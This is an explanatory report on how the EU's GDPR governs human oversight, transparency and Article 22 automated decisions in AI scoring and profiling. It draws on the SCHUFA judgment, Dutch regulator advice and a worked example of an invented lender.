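# Human oversight and transparency for AI that processes personal data under EU data protection law

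## The rules, the people involved and an example

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the general law on how organisations may use information about people in the EU. Its articles do not mention artificial intelligence, but its rules cover a neural network as well as a card index. Under the GDPR, an organisation that lets AI score, sort or select people must tell them what it does with their data, explain certain decisions to them, and make sure that a person can step in. "Human oversight" is the general term for people supervising an automated system and being able to correct, override or stop it.

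The GDPR has applied since May 2018. Companies outside the EU must also follow it when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor how they behave there. Police and prosecutors work under a separate directive, and the EU's own institutions under a parallel regulation. The 2016 text is still in force, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed changes, called the Digital Omnibus, which the EU's legislators are still negotiating. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks the proposed changes in the text.

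### The basic terms

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Information without a name, such as a customer number, a location, an income figure or a score that a model has computed about an applicant, is personal data if someone can trace it to the person it describes.

The scope of "identifiable" is still under discussion. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the national regulators, adopted draft guidelines on it in July 2026. According to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026), the draft treats a person as identifiable if someone can tell them apart from others by means reasonably likely to be used, including means held by a third party. The same file can therefore be personal data for the company that holds the key to it and anonymous for a recipient with no realistic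 way of linking it to anyone. Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026) describes an exception that matters to anyone who buys AI services. When a vendor handles data on a customer's instructions, any data that the customer can trace to a person remain personal data in the vendor's hands.

Processing is any operation on personal data, such as collecting, storing, combining, consulting, disclosing or erasing it. Running a trained model on a loan application and opening the result on a screen are both processing.

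Profiling is a kind of automated processing that evaluates something personal about someone, for example to predict their health, reliability, performance at work or economic situation. Credit scoring is a typical example. Profiling does not always lead to an automated decision, because a company can have a model produce the profile and leave the decision to its staff.

The controller is the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed, and it is responsible for the result. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf, as a cloud company or software vendor often does. Buying a model does not move responsibility to the seller. For example, a bank that uses a purchased model to decide on loans is the controller for those decisions. Two organisations that decide together why and how data are processed are joint controllers, and people can turn to either of them. The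 law calls the person the data are about the "data subject".

### Who supervises

Every member state has at least one independent supervisory authority, such as the AP in the Netherlands, the CNIL in France or the AEPD in Spain. These authorities handle complaints and open their own investigations. They can demand documents, obtain access to premises, order changes, ban processing and impose fines. When a company operates in several member states, the authority where it has its main establishment takes the lead and shares its draft decision with the other authorities concerned.

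The EDPB consists of the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). It can settle a dispute between authorities with a binding decision, but most controllers encounter it through its guidelines. The basic text on automated decisions is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) by the Board's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, which revised them in February 2018. Newer guidelines on other topics also touch on the subject. For example, the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), which deal with online platforms and became final in September 2026, leave open the possibility that a recommender system makes "decisions" in the GDPR's sense when it selects content with serious consequences for someone. Guidelines do not bind the courts, but a controller that departs from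 them should still expect its authority to ask why.

The EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions and has no power over private companies. It describes itself on its website as the Union's independent data protection and AI authority, and it has published more than most regulators on how human oversight works in practice. This material is advice, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) carries a notice that it offers no legal interpretation.

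The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has the final say on what the GDPR means, but a case can take a long time to reach it. The leading case on automated decisions, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), began when a woman in Germany was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

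In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then sued the commissioner in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 that court put the case on hold and asked the CJEU what Article 22 of the GDPR means. The CJEU answered in December 2023 that computing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The CJEU only interprets the law in this procedure, so the Wiesbaden court still had to decide the woman's case.

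### What the articles require

Eight articles carry most of the duties that concern AI.

| Article | What the controller must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Process data lawfully, fairly and openly, for stated purposes; use no more than those purposes need; keep the data accurate and secure; delete them in time; be able to prove all this | Always |
| 12 | Write and answer in concise, plain language, as a rule free of charge | In every contact; replies to requests within one month, or three in complex cases |
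| 13 | Tell people who is using their data, why, on what legal ground and with what rights for them; for automated decisions under Article 22, also give meaningful information about the logic, the significance and the likely consequences | When collecting data from the person |
| 14 | Give much the same information, and name the source of the data | When the data come from elsewhere; within one month at the latest |
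| 15 | Give people a copy of their data and information like that under Articles 13 and 14 | When they ask |
| 22 | Take no solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents; provide safeguards, including human intervention | Before and after the decision |
| 25 | Build data protection into the system, and by default process only the data that each purpose needs | From the design stage on |
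| 35 | Assess the risks in writing, with the measures against them | Before high-risk processing begins |

Article 22 is worded as a right, but the CJEU read it as a prohibition in principle, so a controller can breach it even if nobody has invoked the right or complained. It applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. This report calls a decision that meets all three an Article 22 decision. A controller relying on one of the exceptions in the table still needs a legal ground under Article 6, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation, as it does for all processing of personal data.

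The duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment is broader than the prohibition in Article 22, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Under Article 35, a controller must do an assessment for any systematic and extensive evaluation of people that uses automated processing and leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A company that has a person review the model's output before deciding may therefore fall outside Article 22 but still need to do the assessment.

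### Three jobs that go by the name of oversight

People can stand in very different places around an automated system, and the law attaches different consequences to each.

Prior human review means that a person assesses the case before the decision takes effect. If this person has real influence on the outcome, the decision is not based solely on automated processing, and Article 22 does not apply. The Dutch AP's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human intervention. Merely signing off on the model's result is therefore not enough. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) summarizes the Working Party's guidelines as requiring reviewers to have the authority and competence to change the result and to consider other information besides it. The rest of the GDPR still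 applies to decisions with meaningful human review.

Review on request happens after the system has decided, when the person affected objects and someone with the power to change the decision looks at the case again. The decision was still solely automated when it took effect, so however good the review is, the decision was lawful only if one of the three exceptions covered it. Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on a contract or explicit consent must offer this review and let people put their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, which according to the CJEU include the right to human intervention.

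In continuing supervision, someone follows how the system as a whole behaves over weeks and months, checks samples, and can have it corrected or switched off. This does not by itself change whether a decision is solely automated under Article 22, because that test applies to each decision. If nobody examined a particular refusal, it remains solely automated however closely an analyst watches the averages. The EDPS lists the belief that a supervising human rules out automated decision-making among the common mistakes about oversight. Supervision does help a controller keep data accurate under Article 5, and it supplies the evidence for reviewing and updating the controller's measures, as Article 24 requires.

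The terms for these roles overlap. The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, and it focuses mainly on the moment before an output takes effect. An operator who checks individual cases at that moment is also doing prior human review. The AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems, requires "human oversight" for high-risk systems, whereas data protection lawyers more often speak of "human intervention". Legislators postponed parts of the Act in 2026 after a vote reported by IAPP (2026).

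The effort should match the risk, whatever the role. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) asks for formal, robust and fail-safe procedures where processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, and accepts lighter ones elsewhere. The checklist is for EU institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful well beyond them.

### A lender with 10,000 applications a month

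For example, an invented lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. A model scores each one from 0 to 100, with a higher score indicating a better prospect of repayment. The lender refuses every application that scores below 40, which is 3,000 a month, without anyone looking at them. The other 7,000 go forward.

Of the 3,000 refusals, 150 result from an error, which is 5% of refusals and 1.5% of all applications. Sometimes the data are wrong, for example because a credit agency still lists a debt that the applicant paid off years ago. In other cases the data are right but the model assesses the applicant wrongly. For example, a nurse with a steady job scores 31 after returning from several years abroad with no recent credit history. The remaining 2,850 refusals are correct by the lender's own standards. A real lender would not know how many refusals were errors or which applicants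 were affected. The example leaves out loans that the model wrongly approves, which are a separate problem.

Under the GDPR, the lender is the controller, the applicants are the people affected, and the scoring is profiling. As things stand, the refusals are Article 22 decisions. The recitals, the regulation's explanatory preamble, include the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The lender has duties under both Article 13 and Article 14 because some of the data comes from the application form and some from a credit agency.

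In this example, the human roles help different people. If loan officers examined all 3,000 cases before the letters went out, each of the 150 would at least have a chance of being noticed. Review on request helps only those who ask for it, and some of the 150 won't ask because they will assume that the computer was right. An analyst who follows the monthly figures may notice that people returning from abroad score unusually low and have the model corrected. That would help next month's applicants, but the nurse's application would stay refused unless the lender reviewed past cases.

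The lender first needs to know which principles the safeguards serve, since the articles leave many details open. Then it has to settle whether its refusals are Article 22 decisions and, if so, which exception could cover them. After that it can set up human review and test whether the reviewers catch mistaken refusals. Next it prepares the notice to all applicants and the explanations for those who ask why they were refused. If the lender later replaces its scoring model with a generative model or an AI agent, it has to work through the same questions again, and the answers are less settled. The impact assessment and the duties under the AI Act follow, and then the records it can show an inspector. The assessment comes late because it draws on all the earlier work, but the lender has to complete it before the model scores its first application, so it should start on the first day.

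## How the GDPR's principles justify human oversight and transparency

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles behind the regulation's separate duties. They are lawfulness, fairness and transparency, purpose limitation, data minimisation, accuracy, storage limitation, security and accountability. Many safeguards, such as notices, corrections and records, follow from them. But none of the principles requires a human to take part in a decision. That requirement comes from Article 22, which goes back to a French law of the 1970s. Lawyers still disagree about the article's purpose.

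### What follows from Article 5

The principle of transparency justifies notices because a loan applicant who does not know that a model scored her cannot use her rights to ask for her data, correct a mistake or complain to the supervisory authority. It also justifies explanations, since she can hardly dispute a refusal without knowing the reasons for it. The principle of lawfulness explains why the notice also names the legal ground for the processing, so that she can check it. Fairness requires more than transparency. If the model gives low scores to everyone who has lived abroad, and the lender has no good reason for this, telling them does not make the scoring fair.

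The transparency principle does not settle how much the lender must disclose, or whether disclosure is always the best protection. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, gives the example of software that flags possible tax fraud for closer inspection. The German Tax Code provides for secrecy because people could learn how to avoid the check if the tax office explained its choices. Djeffal suggests that independent oversight may protect people better in such cases.

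Under the accuracy principle, the lender must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are wrong for its purpose. This is a good reason to let people object, because the applicant may be the only one who knows about an error. Some of the 150 mistaken refusals in the example concern applicants whose file still shows a debt they paid off years ago. The nurse who scored 31 after years abroad is a harder case, because the data about her are right and only the prediction is wrong. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) follows the Article 29 Working Party in applying the accuracy principle to every stage of profiling, including the use of the profile in a decision. On a narrower reading, a forecast is an estimate, and one that turns out wrong was not necessarily inaccurate when the lender made it.

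Accuracy alone is not a reason to prefer human correction. An automatic check against the credit agency's current records might remove the old debt more reliably than a loan officer would, and retraining the model might help the next nurse more than any number of human reviews.

Purpose limitation and data minimisation restrict how personal data can be used in human oversight and transparency. A loan officer reviewing a refusal needs to see information relevant to repayment, but not the applicant's old complaints to customer service. An explanation to the applicant should not reveal that two of her neighbours defaulted. If the lender records its reviewers' work to prove that the reviews take place, it cannot simply start using those records to rank staff.

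A lender can also show its reviewers too little. Article 5 requires data to be adequate as well as limited, and an officer who sees only the score cannot judge the case. Even the full file may not be enough. Lazcoz and de Hert quote the legal scholar Maja Brkan, who points out that a reviewer will struggle to justify a different result when a model relies on complex relations among many datasets. If anything, minimisation is a small argument against human review, because every reviewer is one more person who reads the applicant's file.

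Accountability is the reason for keeping records. If the lender claims that officers look at every refusal, it must be able to show who looked, what they saw and what they changed. It also needs records of how the model works. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, drew this conclusion from an earlier version of the right of access. A company that must tell people the logic of a decision has to understand that logic, so it must write down at least which categories of data it uses and what role they play. Storage limitation restricts these records, because the lender may not keep logs about identifiable people for longer than it needs them.

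Even a complete log may show only that officers clicked "confirm" every eight seconds. Levitina notes that the GDPR makes controllers responsible for providing human review but sets no quality requirements for the reviewers, who may trust the machine too much, distrust it without reason or add their own prejudices. Lazcoz and de Hert would consider human intervention meaningful only if the controller can demonstrate that the people involved contribute to lawful, fair and accurate processing. The lender would therefore have to prove its officers' contribution, although it remains unclear how large that contribution must be.

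### From a French database to Article 22

In the 1970s the French government wanted to link the data it held on citizens through a single identifier, in a system called SAFARI. A news report exposed the plan, and the scandal led to the French data protection act of 1978. Djeffal traces the act's rule on automated decisions to the government's 1976 draft, which banned fully automated decisions by courts and public administrations. Parliament extended the ban to private organisations and barred the courts from using computer profiles even as an aid.

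The legislators had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States, but they were thinking mostly of the future. They conceded in their report that human decisions are fallible too, but feared that decisions would lose their humane character and that people would avoid responsibility "in the face of the computer", especially when interpreting the law.

Few countries followed at first. The early German data protection acts had no such rule, and neither did the Council of Europe's convention of 1981. In 1990 the European Commission proposed one for all member states. It was concerned that people lose their influence over a decision when a powerful institution bases it solely on their "data shadow". In 1992 the Commission added that the output of sophisticated software looks objective, so a human decision-maker may "attach too much weight" to it and abdicate their responsibilities.

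The Commission also explained in 1992 how the rule would work for loans. A lender could approve applications automatically, but when the score was negative it had to protect the applicant, for example by delaying the final answer until someone had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. The European Parliament had wanted to allow automated decisions with the person's consent, but the Commission refused, reasoning that consent does little for people in a weaker position, such as a job-seeker dealing with an employer.

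Article 15 of the *Data Protection Directive* (1995) was weaker than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. It required member states to give people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness and had legal or significant effects. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised. Bygrave noted that a country could comply by letting people object, so automated decisions could continue until someone did. The right had little effect in practice. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that it did not cover SCHUFA's credit scoring, whereas the CJEU reached nearly the opposite result under the GDPR in 2023.

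During the GDPR negotiations, the Parliament wanted stricter rules that would also have covered decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing and required a human assessment and an explanation. The final Article 22 left out "predominantly". Explicit consent, which the Commission had rejected in 1992, became an exception, subject to the safeguards in Article 22(3). In *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) concluded that Article 22 looks stronger than its predecessor, but they had doubts.

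The explicit reference to an explanation survived only in recital 71, which helps courts interpret the GDPR but does not create rights by itself. Scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, until the CJEU found one in Article 15, on access to data, in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment. Recital 71 also says that controllers should use appropriate statistical procedures, correct the causes of inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. These measures concern the model, and a controller could take them without human review.

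### Four reasons for involving a person

The oldest reason is dignity, the idea that a machine alone should not judge a human being. Bygrave found this concern behind the Commission's remarks about data shadows. He feared that an incomplete and often misleading data image would count for more than the person. He argued that being judged by a machine could in some circumstances be a significant effect in itself, because it insults the person's dignity. In *Digital Humanism*, Celeste and De Gregorio likewise trace the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to constitutional values.

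Error correction is a more practical reason for human oversight. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

Contestation gives people influence over decisions that affect them. Lazcoz and de Hert regard the right to contest as the core of Article 22(3), and see human intervention and the right to be heard as serving it. The Council of Europe's updated convention of 2018 has a similar emphasis. It protects people from significant automated decisions taken without considering their views, and its wording does not mention a human reviewer.

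The argument from responsibility concerns the organisation more than the applicant. Somebody must control the decision and answer for it, or the organisation can blame the computer. The French legislators feared this, and Lazcoz and de Hert think people usually forget that concern.

The invented lender would organise oversight differently depending on which reason it took most seriously.

| Main reason | What the lender would set up | How it would judge the result |
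|---|---|---|
| Dignity | A loan officer considers all 3,000 refusals before the letters go out, including the 2,850 correct ones | Every applicant received a person's real attention, even if no decision changed |
| Error correction | Reviewers concentrate on cases where the model is unreliable, such as applicants with little credit history, and analysts fix the model | There are fewer wrong decisions than without reviewers; if not, the lender stops the reviews |
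| Contestation | Every refusal comes with usable reasons, an easy way to reply and a reviewer who can reverse it | Applicants with a good case come forward and get a new decision |
| Responsibility | A named manager can suspend the model, and staff keep records and check them | The lender can show who decided what, and why |

The designs overlap, but none can replace all the others. Even officers who consider every refusal with care may make the results worse.

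### Whether human decisions are any better

This last possibility is central to Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He is writing about American public authorities, for example in welfare and bail, so his conclusions do not transfer automatically to a private lender in Europe, but he challenges the idea behind Article 22. He argues that because people always design and train the models, a right to a human decision only makes sense as a right to human judgment after the machine has classified someone. He finds no convincing reason to insist on human judgment at that stage.

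He argues that machine learning often makes fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do. In one study of domestic violence cases, the share of released defendants who reoffended could have fallen from 20% to 10% if the courts had followed a model. He also cites two studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate when they overrode a risk assessment tool. In his largest example, which doesn't involve AI, the differences between judges' sentences almost doubled in some places after the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from the sentencing guidelines in 2005.

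The same can happen to the lender. Suppose its officers examine all 3,000 refusals and correct 100 of the 150 mistakes, but also wrongly reverse 4% of the 2,850 correct refusals, which is 114 cases. That leaves 164 wrong decisions instead of 150. Review would reduce the total only if the officers wrongly reversed fewer than 100 correct refusals.

Huq argues that the problem remains when humans review decisions only on request. Wealth and education may predict who appeals better than the merits of the case do, and people with weak cases will appeal too. Where the law sets a closed list of criteria, new facts may not matter. Correcting individual cases can also delay fixing the system. He would therefore replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which also takes account of due process, privacy and equality. In the statistical sense, a model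 is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the actual rates, so that, for example, about 20 of every 100 applicants given a 20% risk of default do default.

I would have expected less of this argument to survive in Europe than does, but it has a clear gap. -

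## Deciding whether a decision counts as automated

Even if Huq is right that reviewers can make a lender's decisions worse, the lender must know whether its refusals are Article 22 decisions. If they are, it needs an exception and must give applicants extra information and safeguards. Otherwise, an ordinary legal ground under Article 6 is enough. The lender makes this classification itself before the system goes live, but an authority or a court may later disagree.

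### Whether there is a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision", but the CJEU interpreted the term broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (the SCHUFA judgment). It pointed out that Article 22(1) covers both acts with legal effects and acts that affect someone in a similarly significant way, and that under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". The result of a calculation can therefore be a decision, as can a formal act such as a letter of refusal.

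The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), interprets "decision" at least as broadly. Its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), which advises the government on the tax office's selection tools, treats any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual as a decision. The AP argues that otherwise a computer could seriously affect someone without making a "decision", and that person would have no protection. On this reading, the first condition excludes very little.

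The system does not have to use AI either. A lender that automatically refuses everyone with an income below a fixed amount is taking automated decisions, just like one that uses a neural network. The AP applies Article 22 even to tax assessments that a computer draws up from the figures on the return, with no prediction about the taxpayer. It distinguishes these from profiling by looking at the purpose of the processing. Picking out returns above a certain amount because people who declare such amounts often make mistakes is profiling, whereas applying a higher statutory rate above the same amount is not. The distinction matters in the Netherlands because Dutch law gives public bodies a general exception for automated decisions, but not for those based on profiling.

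### When a score is already the decision

A decision is harder to classify when one organisation computes a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay by grouping them with others who have comparable characteristics and assuming they will behave as that group has. It passes the result to banks and other customers, and it argued that only those customers made decisions.

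The court in Wiesbaden saw a gap in this arrangement. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had computed it. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether computing the score is itself a solely automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. SCHUFA objected that the question was pointless, since it had given the woman enough information and had already erased the score. The CJEU answered anyway, because it is for the national court to judge which answers it needs.

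The Court of Justice then found that all three conditions were met. The concept of a decision was broad enough to include a creditworthiness score. The score was based solely on automated processing, because SCHUFA's activity was profiling and the Wiesbaden court had described the calculation as automated. The score also affected loan applicants at least significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers a loan in almost all cases. Where a score plays such a "determining role", computing it is itself an Article 22 decision.

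The CJEU supported this reading with the purpose of Article 22. If the score were only a preparatory step, companies could avoid the article by separating the calculation from the final act, leaving applicants with the gap in protection that the Wiesbaden court had described. Because Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, SCHUFA's scoring is unlawful unless an exception covers it.

The judgment gives limited guidance on human involvement. When the CJEU considered whether the processing was solely automated, it looked at how SCHUFA computed the score, not at what the bank's employees did with it. It considered their conduct only under the third condition, as evidence of how much the score mattered. The CJEU therefore never had to determine how much thought a bank employee must give to a case before the score stops being decisive. It also attached no percentage to the expressions "strongly",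 "in almost all cases" and "determining role".

A 2023 comment on the legal blog Verfassungsblog also points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding by the German court. According to the CJEU's press release, the ruling also binds other national courts facing a similar issue. But a court that finds that banks often lend to people with low scores could reach the opposite result without contradicting the CJEU.

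Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, an article on legal protection against risk profiling, concludes from the judgment that everything depends on how the score affects the recipient's conduct. Applicants and judges can hardly find that out if the organisations involved do not disclose how they use their scores.

### When a person's involvement is enough

The Article 29 Working Party dealt with the more common case, in which an organisation's own staff handle the output. Under its guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If employees routinely apply automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. For human involvement to be more than a "token gesture", someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all the relevant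 data. The Working Party also advised controllers to record in the impact assessment how far people take part in the process, and at what stage.

A decision can therefore be based "solely" on automated processing even if a person handled the case. Being based mainly on it is not enough, since the legislators rejected the word "predominantly". If an officer thinks a case through and gives the score a lot of weight, the decision should fall outside Article 22. This is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA judgment, under which a score that a bank "draws strongly" on can be a decision even though a bank employee formally makes the choice. I think the two are compatible if "draws strongly" describes recipients who hardly ever reach their own conclusion, but the CJEU has not said so.

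The AP further requires the official who steps in to know how the selection rule or algorithm works and understand how it influences the final result, and the organisation must be able to account for this. This standard is hard to meet with a complex model. The AP also says that public bodies that select people by risk may not use a rule whose criteria nobody can properly test, such as the weights in a neural network, because the person affected could then lose the chance to challenge it effectively in court. It wrote this for public authorities, but a private company whose reviewers cannot explain what lowers a score should expect similar questions.

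Timing also matters, because in the AP's view human intervention takes place between the system's choice and the consequences for the person. An official who looks at a flagged file only after the taxpayer has been affected can no longer prevent the consequences and can at best undo them.

### Whether the effects are serious enough

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal position, as a tax assessment, a fine or a permit does. Refusing a loan usually doesn't change the applicant's legal position, because she had no right to the money, but it still counts because it affects her "similarly significantly". Recital 71 gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example.

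In other cases, the Working Party's guidelines require effects great or important enough to deserve attention. Effects meet this test if the decision can significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has a long or permanent impact or, at the extreme, excludes people or discriminates against them. The sum at stake can be small. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU's 2025 case on the right to an explanation, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the CJEU treated the case as one of automated decision-making.

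The AP considers this condition the crucial one because it reads the others so broadly. It admits that the answer varies by case and that it cannot give a binding definition of a term in EU law, but its examples are among the most concrete a regulator has published.

| What follows automatically for the person | Significant, according to the AP? |
|---|---|
| They have to supply more information, which takes time and effort | Normally not |
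| An official carries out an ordinary, foreseeable check of the application | Normally not |
| Someone is more likely to discover a mistake that worked in their favour | Not by itself |
| They are more likely to suffer serious consequences | Possibly, even before any such consequence occurs |
| Other authorities receive the risk flag and can act on it | Probably |
| The flag leads to full checks year after year | Probably |

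The AP also looks at the type of decision rather than the outcome for one person. It infers from the Amsterdam court of appeal's rulings on the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber that a decision that benefits someone can also fall under Article 22. This matters for the invented lender, which has considered only its 3,000 refusals. If its system also grants loans without human review, each approval creates a contract and so has a legal effect. In 1992 the Commission was content to let lenders approve applications automatically, but under the GDPR the lender should assume that automatic approvals need an exception too.

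### Ranking, triage and fraud flags

SCHUFA's credit score led almost directly to a loan being approved or refused. Many other systems only rank people or place them in a queue, and the judgment does not address such systems.

Suppose a company ranks 1,000 job applicants by computer and a recruiter carefully reads only the first 50 applications. The other 950 applicants are rejected because of their rank, without anyone considering them. By the CJEU's reasoning, the ranking is probably a decision about those 950, because the recruiter draws strongly on it in leaving their applications unread. If the recruiter eventually read all 1,000 and used the ranking only to choose where to start, it would be much harder to argue that the ranking significantly affected anyone. The same applies to triage, where a system sorts cases by urgency. A place at the back of the queue may mean only a short delay,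 but it amounts to a refusal if staff never get that far.

In the Netherlands, there has been open disagreement over whether flagging someone for a possible fraud check counts as an automated decision. The Dutch tax office runs every income tax return through selection rules, one of which assumes that first-time homeowners often make mistakes. If a return matches a rule, it can go to an official for checking. If it matches none, the computer issues the assessment. After the SCHUFA judgment, the government began to doubt whether this was lawful. Its law firm advised in March 2024 that selecting someone for an extra check on the basis of a profile was probably an Article 22 decision. As Çapkurt explains, no Dutch sector had a specific law authorising such decisions, so under that advice all risk profiling by Dutch public authorities was unlawful.

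The government then asked the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which came to a more lenient conclusion in October 2024. It did not investigate the tax office's practice, and relied on the description it had received. It separated three situations:

- The computer issues the assessment because no rule matched. The assessment is solely automated and has a legal effect, so it is an Article 22 decision. However, it simply follows the figures on the return, and the profile has no influence on the amount. The Dutch exception for decisions without profiling therefore covers it, with general administrative law providing the safeguards.
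- An official handles the return after a rule matched, and checks whether the assumption behind the rule is true of this taxpayer. The assessment falls outside Article 22, unless the official does not know how the rule works.
- Being selected has consequences of its own, separate from the assessment. Extra questions, a delay or a one-off audit of a business's books are not significant. Repeated selection because of an earlier flag can be, and so can sharing the flag with others.

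The AP also set five general conditions under which public authorities may select people by risk without a specific law. The authority must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, and check for discrimination periodically afterwards. The consequences may begin only after meaningful human intervention, and the selection may not automatically have other significant effects. The person must also be able to find out about the selection by the time they receive the final decision, though the authority may give less detail if more would defeat the purpose of the check.

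The Dutch government adopted this advice, but Çapkurt finds parts of it hard to reconcile with Article 22(1). She also argues that the AP overlooked further requirements for risk profiling in the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The main disagreement is whether being picked out for scrutiny is already a significant effect. The SCHUFA judgment's broad reading of "decision" supports the law firm's view, but the court found a significant effect because people were refused loans, which is far worse than having to answer a few questions. I find the AP's position more convincing for ordinary checks. It becomes weak if the official nearly always confirms the suspicion, because the flag is then decisive, much as SCHUFA's score was.

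The invented lender could apply the same reasoning to a fraud flag that sends 300 applications a month to an investigator. The flag probably raises no problem under Article 22 if the investigator reviews each application before anything happens to the applicant. But if the system blocks the applicant's existing account because of the flag, the significant effect comes before the review. The AP fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 over a similar sequence, the automatic suspension of drivers, and Uber has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

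### Automated content moderation

Online platforms use software to detect and remove illegal posts, often on a scale that human moderators could not handle. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how platforms handle complaints and reports of illegal content. Removing a person's post or suspending their account may also be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The EDPB released draft guidelines on the Digital Services Act and the GDPR for consultation in September 2025. BCLP's *The EU Digital Services Act through a GDPR lens*, a law firm's summary of the draft, reports that platforms handling notices automatically would have to meet the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR and tell users about the automated tools. According to the draft, qualified staff should supervise the suspension of people who repeatedly post manifestly illegal content.

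Google (2025) objected to the draft's interpretation of automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect as "unreasonably expansive", citing the removal of illegal content and the suspension of accounts. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) wanted the EDPB to state that platforms' voluntary searches for illegal content are unlikely to fall under Article 22. It argued that most of the content involved is innocuous and that the searches process little personal data. This is true of many posts, but the argument is weaker for suspensions, because a trader whose account is suspended can lose customers.

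The Board took a different approach in its final guidelines of September 2026. According to its consultation report, the guidelines now recognise content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest, for which the DSA provides suitable safeguards within the meaning of Article 22(2)(b), the exception for decisions authorised by law. Because that exception is needed only for decisions that Article 22 covers, the Board seems to accept that automated moderation can be such a decision, and to permit it on the basis of the DSA.

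The words "substantial public interest" also matter because Article 22(4) allows automated decisions to use sensitive data, such as data about religion or health, only with explicit consent or where a law provides for it for reasons of substantial public interest. Posts often reveal such data about their authors. The solution depends on the DSA's safeguards, so companies cannot use it for other purposes. A lender or employer that automatically removes people from its service needs a different exception.

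### Four versions of the lender

In the first version, the lender keeps its current process. No human takes part in the refusals, so all 3,000 are Article 22 decisions, whether correct (2,850) or mistaken (150).

In the second version, the lender puts a clerk between the score and the letter. The clerk sees a name, a score and a recommendation to refuse, and clicks "confirm" after about eight seconds. At that speed, one person can confirm the month's 3,000 refusals in 6 hours and 40 minutes. The clerk cannot have considered the relevant data and probably has no authority to grant a loan, so the review is a token gesture and the refusals are still solely automated. The lender's records now make it look as if a person decided, but that will not help the lender if an applicant sues. Speed alone does not make a review a token gesture, since a few seconds may be enough to see that an applicant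 is 15 years old, but few applications are that simple.

In the third version, loan officers examine each of the 3,000 cases. They see the application, the credit agency's data and the reasons for the score. They can ask the applicant for documents and grant the loan. At 15 minutes a case, this takes 750 hours a month, the work of roughly five full-time officers. If they use this freedom, the refusals are not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply to them.

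Because 2,850 of the 3,000 refusals are correct, even a perfect officer would confirm 95% of them. A low score would then lead to a refusal "in almost all cases", the phrase the CJEU used about the bank in SCHUFA. The confirmation rate alone therefore cannot distinguish a careful officer from a careless one. The lender needs evidence of how its officers decide, such as notes on what they checked, additional documents they asked for and cases they reversed. A court might still disagree, but this evidence would give the lender a good case that its officers did not simply follow the score.

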